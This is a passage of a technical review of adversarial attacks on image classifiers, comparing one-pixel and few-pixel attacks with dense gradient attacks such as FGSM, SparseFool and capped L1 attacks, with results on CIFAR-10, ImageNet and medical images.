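The attack succeeded two to three times as often on the Kaggle images as on the original ones. The counting method, which records an untargeted success whenever any of the nine targeted attacks works, doesn't explain the difference. When Su and colleagues used the same method on the original set, the success rates were 22.67%, 32.00% and 30.33%, close to those of attacks that aimed for any wrong label from the start.

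For the wrongly labelled images in the Kaggle experiment, the attack still had to change the network's first label to succeed. These images were probably easier to attack, because a network often has low confidence in the labels it gets wrong, but they can't account for most of the gap. The all convolutional network had an accuracy of 86.94%. If the attack had worked on all of the roughly 13% of images that the network got wrong, and on 22.60% of the others, the total success rate would have been about 33%, not 68.71%.

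Most of the difference therefore probably comes from the alterations in the Kaggle set. Su and colleagues point to the networks' higher accuracy and confidence on the original images, which leave the attack a larger margin to overcome. They also modified two of the networks slightly between the experiments, so the images weren't the only thing that changed. For ordinary photographs, the rates of 22.60% to 35.20% are the better guide.

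"One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks" also reports an attack on AlexNet, a network from 2012, that changed the label of 16.04% of 150 ImageNet images. With a sample that small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 23%. The search had to cover 227 × 227 pixels, about 50 times as many as in a CIFAR-10 image, with no more tries. But AlexNet was an easy target. It labelled only 57.26% of the natural images correctly, and it gave the wrong labels produced by the attack an average probability of just 22.91%.

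Comparison with the random search in the table's last row shows that differential evolution helps the attack a great deal against VGG16. Against the all convolutional network, choosing pixels and colours at random worked nearly three quarters as well, and Su and colleagues conclude from this that vulnerable pixels are quite common.

How common vulnerable pixels are depends on the number of random tries, which the paper gives as 100 per image in one place and as 80,000 evaluations for both methods in another. For an even chance of success within 100 tries, about 0.7% of all possible one-pixel changes to an image must fool the classifier. With 80,000 tries, one change in 115,000 would be enough. Vulnerable pixels would be common in the ordinary sense only if the search made 100 tries.

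### How one pixel's effect travels through a network

One pixel contributes to many of the sums in a convolutional layer. The first layer of the all convolutional network has 96 kernels of 3 × 3 pixels. Away from the edges, each kernel covers a given pixel in nine positions, so changing that pixel alters up to 864 sums. A second layer of 3 × 3 kernels spreads the change to an area 5 positions wide, and a third layer spreads it to 7.

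Vargas and Su (2020) introduced propagation maps in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack* to follow this spread. They ran a residual network on an image before and after a one-pixel change. At each position in each layer, they subtracted one set of outputs from the other and kept either the largest or the average difference across the kernels. In a successful attack, the difference began as a small spot, grew and faded in waves, and was strong at more than a quarter of the last layer's positions.

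When Vargas and Su moved the altered pixel in a picture of a cat so that the attack failed, almost no difference reached the last layer. But in other failed attacks, the change spread as strongly as in the successful one. In one picture of a horse, the probability of the correct class fell from 99% to 52%, almost enough to change the label. In a picture of an airplane, it fell only from 100% to 99%, although the change had spread in much the same way.

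Across 1,000 trials, 318 attacks succeeded and 682 failed, and the average size of the difference in each layer didn't distinguish the two groups. Vargas and Su (2019) also compared average maps in the preprint of *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, and the failed changes tended to lie farther from the centre of the image, perhaps because the object is usually in the middle. A large disturbance in the last layer therefore isn't enough for an attack to succeed. Presumably it must also push the scores in the right direction, much as a dense perturbation does almost nothing if its signs are random.

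Vargas and Su then tested how much the pixel's exact position matters. They attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and, whenever an attack succeeded, applied the same change to a different pixel of the original image. They tried one pixel chosen at random from the whole image and one chosen from the attacked pixel's eight neighbours.

| | LeNet | ResNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One-pixel attack | 59% | 33% |
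| Same change at a random pixel | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| Same change at a neighbouring pixel | 33.1% | 31.3% |

The last two rows include only attacks that had succeeded. Changing a neighbouring pixel instead worked about a third of the time, far more often than changing a random one. Vargas and Su conclude that the weak points are receptive fields, the patches of the image that each feed into one unit of the network, rather than individual pixels or units. They cite as support the similar success rates for neighbouring pixels in two quite different networks.

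Overlapping receptive fields probably play a part, since two pixels side by side share six of the nine positions of a 3 × 3 kernel. But the paper's claim that nearby changes give the same result is too strong, because a kernel multiplies neighbouring pixels by different weights, and the attack failed on two thirds of the neighbours. The result would also make sense if neighbouring pixels tend to show the same part of the same object.

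*Understanding the One-pixel Attack* ends with the hypothesis that a changed pixel draws the network away from the parts of the image that normally decide the label. Kotyan and Vargas (2021) looked for this effect in *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images*, using maps of how strongly the network's output responds to each pixel. In their examples of pixel attacks, the area of strongest response moved to the changed pixels or away from them. Under PGD, it stayed around the object but became more diffuse. These results fit the hypothesis and suggest that the two attacks may produce wrong labels in different ways, but they come from a handful of example images, with no measurement of how often each pattern occurs.

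### Changes that could happen by accident

Tsai and colleagues argue that single pixels are worth studying for a practical reason, which is that one could be altered by chance through a faulty medical instrument, a processing error or a careless engineer. Most dense attacks take knowledge and intent. It is much harder to imagine accidental noise having the same effect as a dense attack, because it would have to shift thousands of features in the right direction at once.

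Researchers attacked a residual network on several sets of medical images, using 100 candidates and up to 100 generations. In one dataset, changing one pixel made the network classify 64% of normal chest X-rays as pneumonia, but no pneumonia images as normal. In a COVID-19 dataset, it made the network classify 21% of normal images as one of two diseases, and 1.5% of the COVID images and 4% of the pneumonia images as normal. On photographs of skin lesions, success ranged from 4% for the most common class, which the network recognised 95% of the time without an attack, to 80% for a rare class, which it recognised only 35% of the time without one.

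The highest success rates, from 85% to 95%, came from a set of chest X-rays in which an image can have several disease labels, and an attack counted as a success if it added or removed a single label. Between 28% and 54% of the diseased images in this set lost all their labels and so became "normal". However, the network was trained without any normal images, and an image was classed as normal whenever no disease reached a probability of 50%.

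All these rates come from a directed search, so they don't measure how often a real fault would change a diagnosis. Vargas and Su's test of random pixels is closer to an accidental fault. Combined with the success rates of the original attacks, their results imply a wrong label for about 1% of all CIFAR-10 images with ResNet and 3% with LeNet. The colour of those pixels was already tuned to the image, so an untuned fault would presumably cause fewer errors. A broken sensor that altered the same pixel in thousands of images could still cause some errors, even at a very low rate.

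Tsai and colleagues interviewed a doctor who expected little harm from a single altered image, because doctors look at several images of a patient from different angles and also use medical records. He was concerned only about results being changed from disease to normal, because a false alarm usually leads to further examination.

### Is accumulation still needed as an explanation?

Su and colleagues found that changing one pixel was enough to change the label of a considerable number of images. They conclude that Goodfellow and colleagues' assumption that many small changes accumulate "might not be necessary" to explain why networks are so sensitive.

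That is literally correct, but it contradicts the accumulation argument less than it seems to. The argument shows that many small changes are sufficient to produce a wrong label, which remains true even if a single large change can also produce one. The one-pixel result only rules out the stronger view that all adversarial examples depend on accumulation over many features of the input.

The change is also large by the measure that the accumulation argument uses. In successful attacks on the Kaggle images, the pixel's colour values moved by an average of 123 to 145 out of 255, depending on the network, and by 158 on AlexNet. Su and colleagues write that they have explained a sensitivity to small perturbations without accumulation, but by "small" they mean the number of pixels. In L2, the one-pixel change is smaller than a common dense one. Its length is about 213 to 251, the same as moving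 every feature of a CIFAR-10 image by 4 or 5.

A linear classifier can also be fooled by changing one pixel, so a successful one-pixel attack does not show that the network behaves nonlinearly. In the example with equal weights of 0.001, moving one pixel's three features by 123 shifts the score by 0.37, much less than the margin of 2. The same change would alter the classification if that pixel's weights were five and a half times as large, or if the margin were only 0.3. A successful one-pixel attack therefore means that influence is concentrated in some pixels, that the image was already close to another class, or both.

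Concentrated influence and thin margins both seem to occur. In the locality test, a change that works at one pixel rarely works at a random one, which suggests that influence is concentrated. The higher success rates on the altered Kaggle images suggest thin margins, as do the results for skin lesions at the two extremes.

The attack failed on 64.8% to 77.4% of the images in the original CIFAR-10 test set, depending on the network. One of the paper's table captions nevertheless claims that one pixel is enough for "most of the natural images", next to success rates of 35.20% and 31.40%. In the later experiment by Vargas and Su, the attack also failed on two thirds of the images with ResNet. It succeeded on more than half only with LeNet, a small network of a type first used for reading digits.

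A failed search doesn't prove that no harmful pixel exists. Su and colleagues expect that more generations or a larger population would raise the success rates, but they also observe that attacks on the Kaggle images always succeeded in early generations, so extra generations alone probably wouldn't help much. Until someone tries every pixel and colour on the images where the search failed, the measured rates are lower bounds.

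The propagation maps suggest that effects may accumulate inside the network even when the attack changes only one pixel. The altered pixel enters hundreds of sums in the first layer, and by the last layer the change can extend over a large part of the grid. The final scores combine the resulting differences, and if many of them favor the same wrong class, they add up much as thousands of small input changes do in a dense attack. The maps can't confirm this because they show the size of the differences but not their direction.

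## The case that the two attacks are ends of one scale

FGSM changes every feature because it combines a linear approximation of the network's score with an L∞ budget. With a different budget, the same approximation can lead to changing far fewer features, or just one. Dense and one-pixel attacks may therefore be two solutions to one problem, with few-pixel attacks in between. If so, an attacker should be able to gradually reduce the largest change, compensate by changing more features, and still fool the network at every step.

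### One gradient, four budgets

An attacker wants to raise a wrong class's lead over the correct class as much as the budget allows. As in the accumulation argument, a perturbation raises this lead by about the sum of each feature's change times its gradient. For example, an image might have only three features, with values 155, 250 and 100 and gradients 0.004, −0.002 and 0.001.

| Budget | Best change to the three features | Rise in the lead |
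| --- | --- | --- |
| L∞ of 6 | +6, −6, +6 | 0.042 |
| L2 of 6 | +5.2, −2.6, +1.3 | 0.027 |
| L1 of 6 | +6, 0, 0 | 0.024 |
| L0 of one feature | 0, −250, 0 | 0.5 |

The L∞ solution is the FGSM step, which uses only the signs of the gradients. L1 and L2 limit the combined change across all features. Under L1, a change of a given size counts the same on any feature, so the entire change should go to the feature with the largest gradient. L2 squares each change, so large changes count disproportionately, and the best perturbation changes each feature in proportion to its gradient.

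An L0 budget limits only how many features change, so the attacker ranks features by the gradient multiplied by the room each has to move. The second feature in the example has half the gradient of the first, but it can fall by 250 while the first can rise by only 100, so its product is larger. With a budget of k features, the attacker moves the k features with the largest products to their limits. For a one-pixel attack, the attacker adds up the products of each pixel's three features and picks the pixel with the highest total.

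As *Understanding Adversarial Training* (2015) points out, the L∞, L2 and L1 solutions all come from the same gradient. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, go further and derive all three from a single formula. For an Lp budget of ε, the best change to feature i, whose gradient is gᵢ, is

δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) · (|gᵢ| / ‖g‖)^(1/(p − 1))

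The lead rises by ε‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the Lq norm of the gradient and 1/p + 1/q = 1. When p is infinite, q is 1 and ‖g‖ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. When p is 2, q is also 2. When p is 1, q is infinite and ‖g‖ is the largest of those absolute values.

The exponent 1/(p − 1) determines how strongly the attack concentrates on influential features. Suppose one feature has twice the gradient of another. As p becomes very large, the exponent approaches zero and both features change by the same amount. The more influential feature changes 1.4 times as much at p = 3, twice as much at p = 2, four times as much at p = 1.5 and 1,024 times as much at p = 1.1. As p approaches 1, the less influential feature's share vanishes. For a linear score, FGSM and a single-feature attack are therefore the two ends of a continuous scale.

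Ties between features complicate the L1 end of the scale. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) shows that when several features tie for the largest gradient, an attacker can divide an L1 budget among them in any proportion without weakening the attack. In the accumulation example, where all weights had the same size, an L1 budget of 765 raises the score by 0.765 whether it goes to one pixel or to all 1,024.

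The other complication is that image values must stay between 0 and 255, so an attacker can't spend an L1 budget of 765 on a single feature. One feature can change by at most 255, and usually by less. Croce and Hein show in *Mind the box* (2021) that the best L1 step therefore changes several features, and that their number depends on both the gradient and the image. The attacker changes the most influential feature as far as the range allows, then the next, until the budget is used up. If the original values were spread evenly between 0 and 255, a budget of 765 would be enough to change six or seven features on average.

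### How influential one pixel must be

The linear approximation can also be used to compare the two extreme attacks. Let m be the average absolute gradient over all 3,072 features of a CIFAR-10 image. Changing every feature by 8 in the right direction raises the wrong class's lead by 8 × 3,072 × m, or 24,576m. Changing one pixel's three features by 255 raises it by 765 times their average absolute gradient. The two effects are equal when the pixel's average is 24,576m / 765, or about 32m.

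This condition is hard to meet because the pixel makes up a tenth of a percent of the image but would have to account for over 3% of the sum of all the absolute gradients. If the gradients followed a bell curve, even the largest of the 3,072 would typically be only four or five times the average. Each of the pixel's three colour values would also have to start at one extreme, with its gradient pointing towards the other. The successful one-pixel attacks on Kaggle images moved the colour values by only about half the range on average, and a change of that size would need gradients 57 to 67 times the average. On a 224 × 224 ImageNet image, a full change of 255 would need gradients about 1,570 times the average.

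But a pixel only has to overcome the margin to fool the network, and a dense attack with a budget of 8 often does far more than that. In the accumulation example, where the margin was 2, a pixel with 2.6 times the average weight would be enough if all its features could move by 255. The factor of 32 explains why dense attacks can exceed the margin by so much more, but it doesn't rule out one-pixel attacks succeeding on the images with the smallest margins.

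All these numbers depend on the gradient at the original image remaining accurate throughout the change. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that FGSM comes close to the best possible L∞ attack, with an error that shrinks with the square of the budget. This guarantee is useful for small changes, but a change of 255 is 32 times as large as a change of 8, so the error from curvature along that one feature is about a thousand times as large.

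### SparseFool: few-pixel changes from a flat boundary

An attack that relies on gradients to find large changes therefore has to correct itself as it goes. *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2019) describes one such attack. Finding the smallest number of features that changes a label is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Researchers usually minimise the L1 size of the perturbation instead, because an L1 budget favours a few large changes.

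DeepFool is an attack that repeatedly treats the network as linear and moves the image towards the nearest point where the label would change. With L1 distance in place of L2, it fooled a VGG-16 network on almost 100% of ImageNet images by changing an average of 0.037% of the pixels, or about 19 of them. However, the changes often pushed pixel values outside the valid range of 0 to 255, and after clipping to that range the success rate fell to 13%. Clipping hardly affects a dense perturbation, because each feature contributes very little, but it can remove much of a sparse one's effect.

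SparseFool takes the valid range into account from the start:

1. Run the ordinary L2 version of DeepFool to find a point just across the boundary between the correct class and a wrong one.
2. At that point, subtract the gradient of the correct class's score from the gradient of the wrong class's score. This gives each feature a weight. Treat the boundary as a flat surface perpendicular to this list of weights.
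3. Pick the feature with the largest absolute weight, and move it as far as necessary to reach the surface or as far as the valid range allows.
4. If the image hasn't reached the surface, leave that feature at its limit and repeat step 3 with the next largest weight.
5. Run the network on the altered image. If the label is still correct, return to step 1 and start from the altered image.

Suppose the wrong class needs to gain 6, and the three largest weights are 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01. Changing the first feature by 150 would supply the whole gain. If that feature can change by only 100, it supplies 4, and changing the second feature by 100 supplies the other 2, so the third doesn't change. Steps 3 and 4 therefore apply the L1 rule within the limits of the image.

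Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, explains that step 5 is necessary because the boundary is only locally flat. A large change can move the image away from the flat part, so that it reaches the imagined surface without crossing the real boundary. SparseFool can also aim for a point some way beyond the boundary, which makes the attack faster and more reliable but changes more pixels.

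On four ImageNet networks, SparseFool changed the label of every image. It changed a median of 0.14% to 0.29% of the pixels, depending on the network. When Modas and colleagues instead set a similar number of randomly chosen values to 0 or 255, they fooled the networks on only 10% to 18% of the images. On CIFAR-10, SparseFool again succeeded on every image, changing a median of 11 pixels for one network and 13 for another.

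For comparison, they ran the search from the one-pixel attack with one pixel, then with two, and so on until the label changed. It succeeded on every image in a sample of 100 from CIFAR-10, with a median of about two pixels. SparseFool's larger numbers come from its approximations, and when a one-pixel attack fails on an image, changing one or two more pixels may be enough to get a wrong label. On the MNIST digits, SparseFool needed fewer pixels, with a median of 13 compared with 74 for the extended one-pixel search.

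SparseFool also lets the attacker limit the change to each value. In one ImageNet example, it changed 0.227% of the pixels with a limit of 255, 1.058% with a limit of 30 and 4.296% with a limit of 10. A second image needed 0.169%, 0.839% and 3.202% at the same limits. In both, lowering the limit by a factor of 25.5 required about 19 times as many pixels, and the wrong label stayed the same. Across 100 images, SparseFool always changed the label, whatever the limit. Modas and colleagues describe the number of changed pixels as nearly constant for limits above about 25, but both examples needed four to five times as many pixels at 30 as at 255.

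### The same total change, spread more widely

These examples show that an attacker can replace large changes with more small ones, but the total change could vary. *How Much Do L1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) kept the L1 budget fixed and lowered a cap on the change to each feature from the full range of 255 to 64, 32, 16, 8, 4 and 2.

The main L1 budget was 1,020 for CIFAR images and 5,100 for ImageNet images, measured in steps on the 0 to 255 color scale. On CIFAR-10, that is enough to turn one pixel from black to white and change one more feature (a single color value) by the full 255. Changing every feature by 8 would take about 24 times as much. Even if no feature can change by more than 2, an attack can use the whole budget by changing 510 features, a sixth of the image.

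They adapted three existing attacks. APGD-L1, which comes from *Mind the box*, takes gradient steps and adjusts their length as it goes. SLIDE uses only the 1% of features with the largest gradients at each step. FMN-L1 looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. With a cap in place, the program corrects any perturbation that breaks the limits. It shortens every change by the same amount, removes those too small to shorten, and cuts the rest to the cap and the valid range. It chooses the amount so that the total just fits the budget. (Without the cap, this is close to the L1 projection in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019).)

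The attacks targeted six networks with standard training, five convolutional and one transformer (ViT-B/16), for a total of 18 combinations. For each combination, Shirian and colleagues looked for the lowest cap that kept at least 95% of the uncapped success rate. Each cell in the table gives that cap, followed by the success rates without and with it.

| Images and network | APGD-L1 | SLIDE | FMN-L1 |
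| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 16: 96.0% → 92.7% | 32: 90.8% → 88.6% | 16: 96.0% → 92.3% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 8: 96.9% → 93.0% | 32: 89.3% → 88.1% | 16: 96.4% → 95.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 8: 97.5% → 93.9% | 32: 93.3% → 91.8% | 8: 96.2% → 92.4% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 2: 97.4% → 98.3% | 8: 91.4% → 87.3% | 2: 92.2% → 89.9% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4: 89.0% → 85.0% | 8: 86.3% → 83.4% | 8: 89.7% → 88.8% |
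| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 4: 63.5% → 67.3% | 8: 71.1% → 68.3% | 16: 76.0% → 74.0% |

No combination needed a cap above 32, and the median cap was 8. The median combination kept 97% of its uncapped success, while its peak change fell by about 80%. The low caps are more informative than the 97%, since the selection rule guaranteed at least 95%. With a stricter rule of 99%, the median cap rose to 32 and the highest to 64, so the last few percent of success did depend on larger changes.

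Doubling the budget from half its main value to the full value allowed a lower cap in ten combinations and made no difference in the other eight. That fits the linear picture, because a larger budget allows more features to be changed when each can change only a little.

#### How spread out the perturbations were

A capped attack might look less concentrated only because it uses less of its budget. To rule this out, Shirian and colleagues measured the L1 size of each successful capped perturbation and ran the uncapped attack on the same image with that size as its budget. They used APGD-L1 and SLIDE on up to 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 ImageNet images.

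The comparison uses effective support, which is the squared L1 norm of a perturbation divided by its squared L2 norm. If a perturbation changes only k features, all by the same amount, its effective support is k. Turning one pixel from black to white gives an effective support of 3, and changing every CIFAR-10 feature by 8 gives 3,072. When the changes differ in size, small ones count for less. The table gives medians, with peak changes in units of 1/255.

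| Images and attack | Peak change, uncapped | Peak change, capped | Effective support, uncapped | Effective support, capped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, APGD-L1 | 78 | 16 | 37.2 | 90.2 |
| CIFAR-10, SLIDE | 73 | 32 | 38.1 | 55.1 |
| ImageNet, APGD-L1 | 117 | 4 | 215.2 | 1,769.5 |
| ImageNet, SLIDE | 39 | 8 | 502.3 | 980.5 |

The capped perturbations were clearly more spread out for the same total change. The uncapped attacks succeeded on 97% to nearly 100% of these images, so both ways of distributing the change worked. If a handful of features had far more influence than the rest, a low cap would have made most of these attacks fail.

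But the capped perturbations were not dense. On CIFAR-10, the median effective support of about 90 for APGD-L1 is only 3% of the 3,072 features, and on average 5% of the features carried almost 99% of the total change. On ImageNet, 1,769.5 is just over 1% of the features. Measured by ratios, an effective support of 90 is about halfway along the scale, since it is 30 times that of a single pixel and a fully dense change has 34 times as much.

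The uncapped perturbations were not close to a one-pixel attack either. The linear rule for L1 would put a budget of 1,020 on about nine features if the starting values were evenly spread, but the effective support was about 37. This is probably because the gradient changes from step to step and can favour different features each time. The experiment therefore covers only a middle part of the scale.

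#### Why cutting off the large changes afterwards fails

The program applied the cap while the attack was still searching. Shirian and colleagues also tried a simpler method on 4,750 CIFAR-10 images, letting an uncapped attack finish and then reducing any change above 16 to 16. With this method, the success rate was 46.7% for APGD-L1 and 3.8% for FMN-L1, compared with about 92% for each when the cap applied throughout.

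A finished perturbation therefore depends on its large changes, even though another perturbation can work without them. Cutting them down removes part of the effect, and no other features make up for the loss. FMN-L1 probably suffers most because it looks for the smallest perturbation that works, which leaves little effect to spare. The same problem explains why L1-DeepFool's success rate collapsed after clipping. Anyone who tested the one-scale view only by clipping finished perturbations would wrongly conclude that concentration is necessary.

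#### When a tighter cap appears to help

In two of the 18 combinations, the capped attack succeeded more often than the uncapped one. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped search must have missed some that would have worked.

The largest gap was with APGD-L1 on ViT-B/16, where success rose from 63.5% without a cap to 78.75% with a cap of 32. The selected cap of 4 gave 67.25%, which is 106% of the uncapped rate but only 85% of the attack's best rate. The percentages of success retained are therefore relative to the success rate each search happened to reach.

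More searching narrowed a similar gap on ResNet-50. After one run on 700 images, APGD-L1's success rate was 88.7% without a cap and 92.7% with a cap of 64. After five runs, the rates were 92.4% and 94.4%. On CIFAR-10, running APGD-L1 five times instead of once raised both the capped and uncapped rates by about two percentage points, so the selected cap of 16 still kept nearly 96% of the uncapped success. The general result therefore seems fairly safe for that network, though not equally safe for all six.

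#### Measured visual differences

Lower caps also reduced two learned perceptual distances, LPIPS and DISTS, which compare images by a neural network's responses to them. On ResNet-50, the median LPIPS distance from the original image fell by 68% for APGD-L1, 38% for FMN-L1 and 26% for SLIDE. The corresponding reductions in DISTS were 62%, 33% and 18%. The distances also fell when Shirian and colleagues compared only images on which an attack had fooled the classifier both with and without the cap. The study did not test whether people notice the difference.

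*Don't Waste the Noise* (2026), a companion paper by two of the same researchers, also starts with a shared L1 budget and a limit on each feature. It uses the gradient at the original image to guide how the attack distributes that budget across features.

### The search algorithm also affects sparsity

The linear formula predicts that perturbations become steadily more concentrated as p falls towards 1. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (Duhme, Eilers and Jiang, 2026) tested values of p from 1 to 2 on five convolutional networks and four transformers, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, photographs of flowers and pictures of German traffic signs. For a fair comparison, they set the budget separately for each p so that the attack reduced accuracy to a third of its original level.

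They measured sparsity with the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality, and the Hoyer measure, which is 1 when a single feature changes and 0 when all change equally. The Hoyer measure depends on the same ratio of L1 to L2 as effective support, but it places perturbations differently along the scale. A black-to-white pixel in a CIFAR-10 image scores 0.99 on the Hoyer measure. The October study's median capped perturbation for APGD-L1 scores 0.84, which is much closer to a single pixel than to a dense change.

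As expected, perturbations generally became less sparse as p rose to 2. But both measures of sparsity had a peak near p = 1.3 instead of rising steadily towards p = 1, and for adversarially trained networks this peak was the overall maximum.

Duhme and colleagues attribute the irregularity mainly to a change of algorithm. At p = 1 they used APGD-L1, and for every higher value they used Auto-Frank-Wolfe (AFW), an attack that works with any p above 1. When p increased from 1 to 1.01, the budget hardly changed shape, but sparsity changed sharply. For most networks, APGD-L1 altered more pixels than AFW did at 1.01. (One sentence of the paper gives the opposite order, but its results and discussion agree that APGD-L1 was less sparse.)

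The switch explains a drop in sparsity at p = 1 itself. It can't fully explain a peak at 1.3, because AFW produced all the perturbations on both sides of that peak. The limited range of pixel values may contribute, because when p is very close to 1, the most influential features quickly reach black or white and the attack has to change others. In any case, an attack's norm alone doesn't determine its place on the scale, because two algorithms with almost the same budget can find perturbations that differ noticeably in how many features they change.

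The study also found that perturbations varied more smoothly across the image as p increased to about 1.4, after which smoothness levelled off. The best compromise between sparsity and smoothness was around p = 1.3 for convolutional networks and usually between 1.4 and 1.5 for transformers. The experiment stopped at p = 2, so it didn't cover the L∞ attacks at the dense end of the scale.

### Networks trained to resist attacks

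Replacing large changes with small ones works less reliably on networks that have had adversarial training, which means they were trained on attacked images. Shirian and colleagues tested APGD-L1 and SLIDE on four such networks. The median cap that kept 95% of the attacks' uncapped success was 64, compared with 8 for standard networks.

The results also varied much more. On a CIFAR-10 network trained against L1 attacks, APGD-L1 needed a cap of 32 and SLIDE needed one of 64. Both needed a cap of 64 on a network trained against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together. On two transformers trained against L∞ attacks, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet, APGD-L1 lost more than 5% of its success at every cap below the full range. SLIDE needed a cap of 64 on the CIFAR-10 transformer and 4 on the ImageNet one.

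A network trained to ignore small changes in every feature would plausibly remain more sensitive to large changes, which would explain the results for APGD-L1. The cap of 4 for SLIDE doesn't fit this explanation, but it is based on only 44 images, the 6% of 731 on which SLIDE fooled the ImageNet transformer.

Modas and colleagues had found a similar difference with SparseFool. On CIFAR-10, it still easily fooled a ResNet-18 trained against L∞ attacks, though it had to change 2.44% of the pixels instead of 1.27%. They conclude that sparse and L∞ perturbations exploit different patterns in the images. This is a serious objection to the one-scale view, because if the two attacks differed only in how they distribute the change, training against one should help more against the other.

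The formula that Lyu and colleagues derived suggests how the same gradient could explain both attacks even when training protects against only one of them. The effect of an L∞ attack depends on the sum of all the absolute gradients, so training against it tends to reduce that sum. The effect of an L1 attack depends only on the largest gradients. A network could greatly lower the sum by shrinking thousands of small gradients and still keep a few large ones for a sparse attack to use.

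The February experiment is consistent with the reply. Duhme and colleagues trained networks on attacks with p chosen at random between 1 and 2, a method that penalizes the largest gradients more than L∞ training does. To fool these networks, attacks with p near 1 had to change a much larger share of the pixels, and almost the whole image when the network was a transformer.

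## Which attack succeeds more often, and at what cost

Almost any attack can fool an undefended network on every image if its budget, the amount it may change the image, is large enough. SparseFool did so by perturbing more pixels until the label changed, and a dense attack can keep raising its limit on the change to each feature. A success rate therefore means little without the budget, and comparing a dense attack with a one-pixel attack requires deciding which per-feature limit to treat as equivalent to changing one pixel.

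### What a fair comparison holds equal

Comparing the two attacks at equal L2 length is the obvious choice, but it favours the dense attack. Turning one black pixel white has nearly the same L2 length as changing every feature of a CIFAR-10 image by 8. Under the linear approximation, the perturbation of a given L2 length that most raises the wrong class's lead is a dense one. If all features have equally large gradients, it raises the lead 32 times as much as a one-pixel change on a CIFAR-10 image and 224 times as much on a 224 × 224 ImageNet image (the square roots of the numbers of pixels). A one-pixel change can come close only if that pixel has most of the gradient, or if the network responds to a large change more strongly than its gradient predicts.

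One could instead set the two budgets so that the attacks are equally visible. This comparison is appropriate when the attacker wants the changes to go unnoticed, but it requires experiments with viewers, because no norm reliably predicts what people notice.

Another option is to plot each attack's success rate against its budget and compare the whole curves, which prevents anyone from picking the one budget that suits their argument. However, the budget is a number of pixels on one curve and a size of change on the other, so the curves are comparable only after converting both budgets to a shared measure, such as L2.

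### A table assembled from separate experiments

The best-known comparison comes from the original one-pixel study by Su and colleagues. It sets their results on the original CIFAR-10 test set beside those for Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's greedy local search and the fast gradient sign method. "Confidence" is the average probability that the network gave to its wrong labels.

| Attack | Pixels changed | Network | Success rate | Confidence |
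| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-pixel | 1 | Network in Network | 35.20% | 60.08% |
| One-pixel | 1 | VGG16 | 31.40% | 53.58% |
| Local search | 33 | Network in Network | 97.89% | 72% |
| Local search | 30 | VGG16 | 97.98% | 77% |
| Fast gradient sign | 1,024 | Network in Network | 93.67% | 93% |
| Fast gradient sign | 1,024 | VGG16 | 90.93% | 90% |

The table can't support the apparent conclusion that changing about 30 well-chosen pixels works better than changing all 1,024. It doesn't give the size of the fast gradient step, which largely determines that attack's success rate. The two attacks may also have been tested on different networks. The table credits the fast gradient rows to Goodfellow and colleagues, whose own CIFAR-10 experiment used a maxout network, while the local-search rates come from Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, who trained their own networks.

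The rates also have different denominators, because only the local-search rates include images that the network had mislabelled before the attack, which count as successes. Counted the same way, a one-pixel success rate of 35.20% on a network that labels 88% of images correctly would become about 43%. That is still less than half the local-search rate, so the gap between changing one pixel and changing 30 is probably real, though its exact size is uncertain.

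Su and colleagues also tested three-pixel and five-pixel attacks on the altered Kaggle images. On the all convolutional network, changing three pixels instead of one raised the untargeted success rate from 68.71% to 86.53% and the targeted rate from 19.82% to 40.57%. With five pixels, the rates were 86.34% and 44.00%. The untargeted rate appears to level off after three pixels, but the paper's text and one of its captions are inconsistent about whether the five-pixel test used the same network.

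### The same images, attacked both ways

Kotyan and Vargas (2022), in *Adversarial robustness assessment*, ran a much better controlled comparison. They used the same black-box search method for both attacks and tested them on the same 100 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images and seven undefended networks. Earlier one-pixel studies had used four of the networks: LeNet, ResNet, Network in Network and the all convolutional network. The others were WideResNet (a residual network with more kernels per layer), DenseNet (whose layers also receive earlier layers' outputs directly) and CapsNet (which groups its units into small vectors and recomputes for each image where to send their outputs).

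Both attacks used the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, or CMA-ES, to search for changes. It draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, measures how much each one reduces the probability of the correct class, then moves and reshapes the distribution towards the best ones. Each candidate in the few-pixel attack has five numbers per pixel, as in the original one-pixel search. Each candidate in the dense attack has 3,072 numbers, one change per feature. The two attacks could try nearly the same number of candidates per image, up to 40,000 and 39,200.

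Each attack ran at levels 1, 3, 5 and 10, but the shared names are misleading because the budgets are not equivalent. At level 10, the few-pixel attack can change ten pixels to any colour, while the dense attack can change every feature by up to 10 out of 255.

| Network and attack | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | Level 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WideResNet, few-pixel | 11% | 55% | 75% | 94% |
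| WideResNet, dense | 15% | 97% | 98% | 100% |
| CapsNet, few-pixel | 21% | 37% | 49% | 57% |
| CapsNet, dense | 13% | 34% | 72% | 97% |

Changing one pixel succeeded more often than a dense change of 1 on four of the seven networks. The dense attack did better on six networks at level 3 and on all seven at level 5. At level 10 it did better on four, while the few-pixel attack led on the other three by two to four percentage points. With 100 images, gaps that small could easily be chance. The 11% success rate for one pixel on WideResNet, for example, is compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 19%.

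Success rates were higher on a second set of images. Changing one pixel fooled WideResNet on 20% of these images, up from 11% on the first set, and ResNet on 29%, up from 12%. The dense attack at level 1 also succeeded more often on six of the seven networks, so the second set was probably easier to attack.

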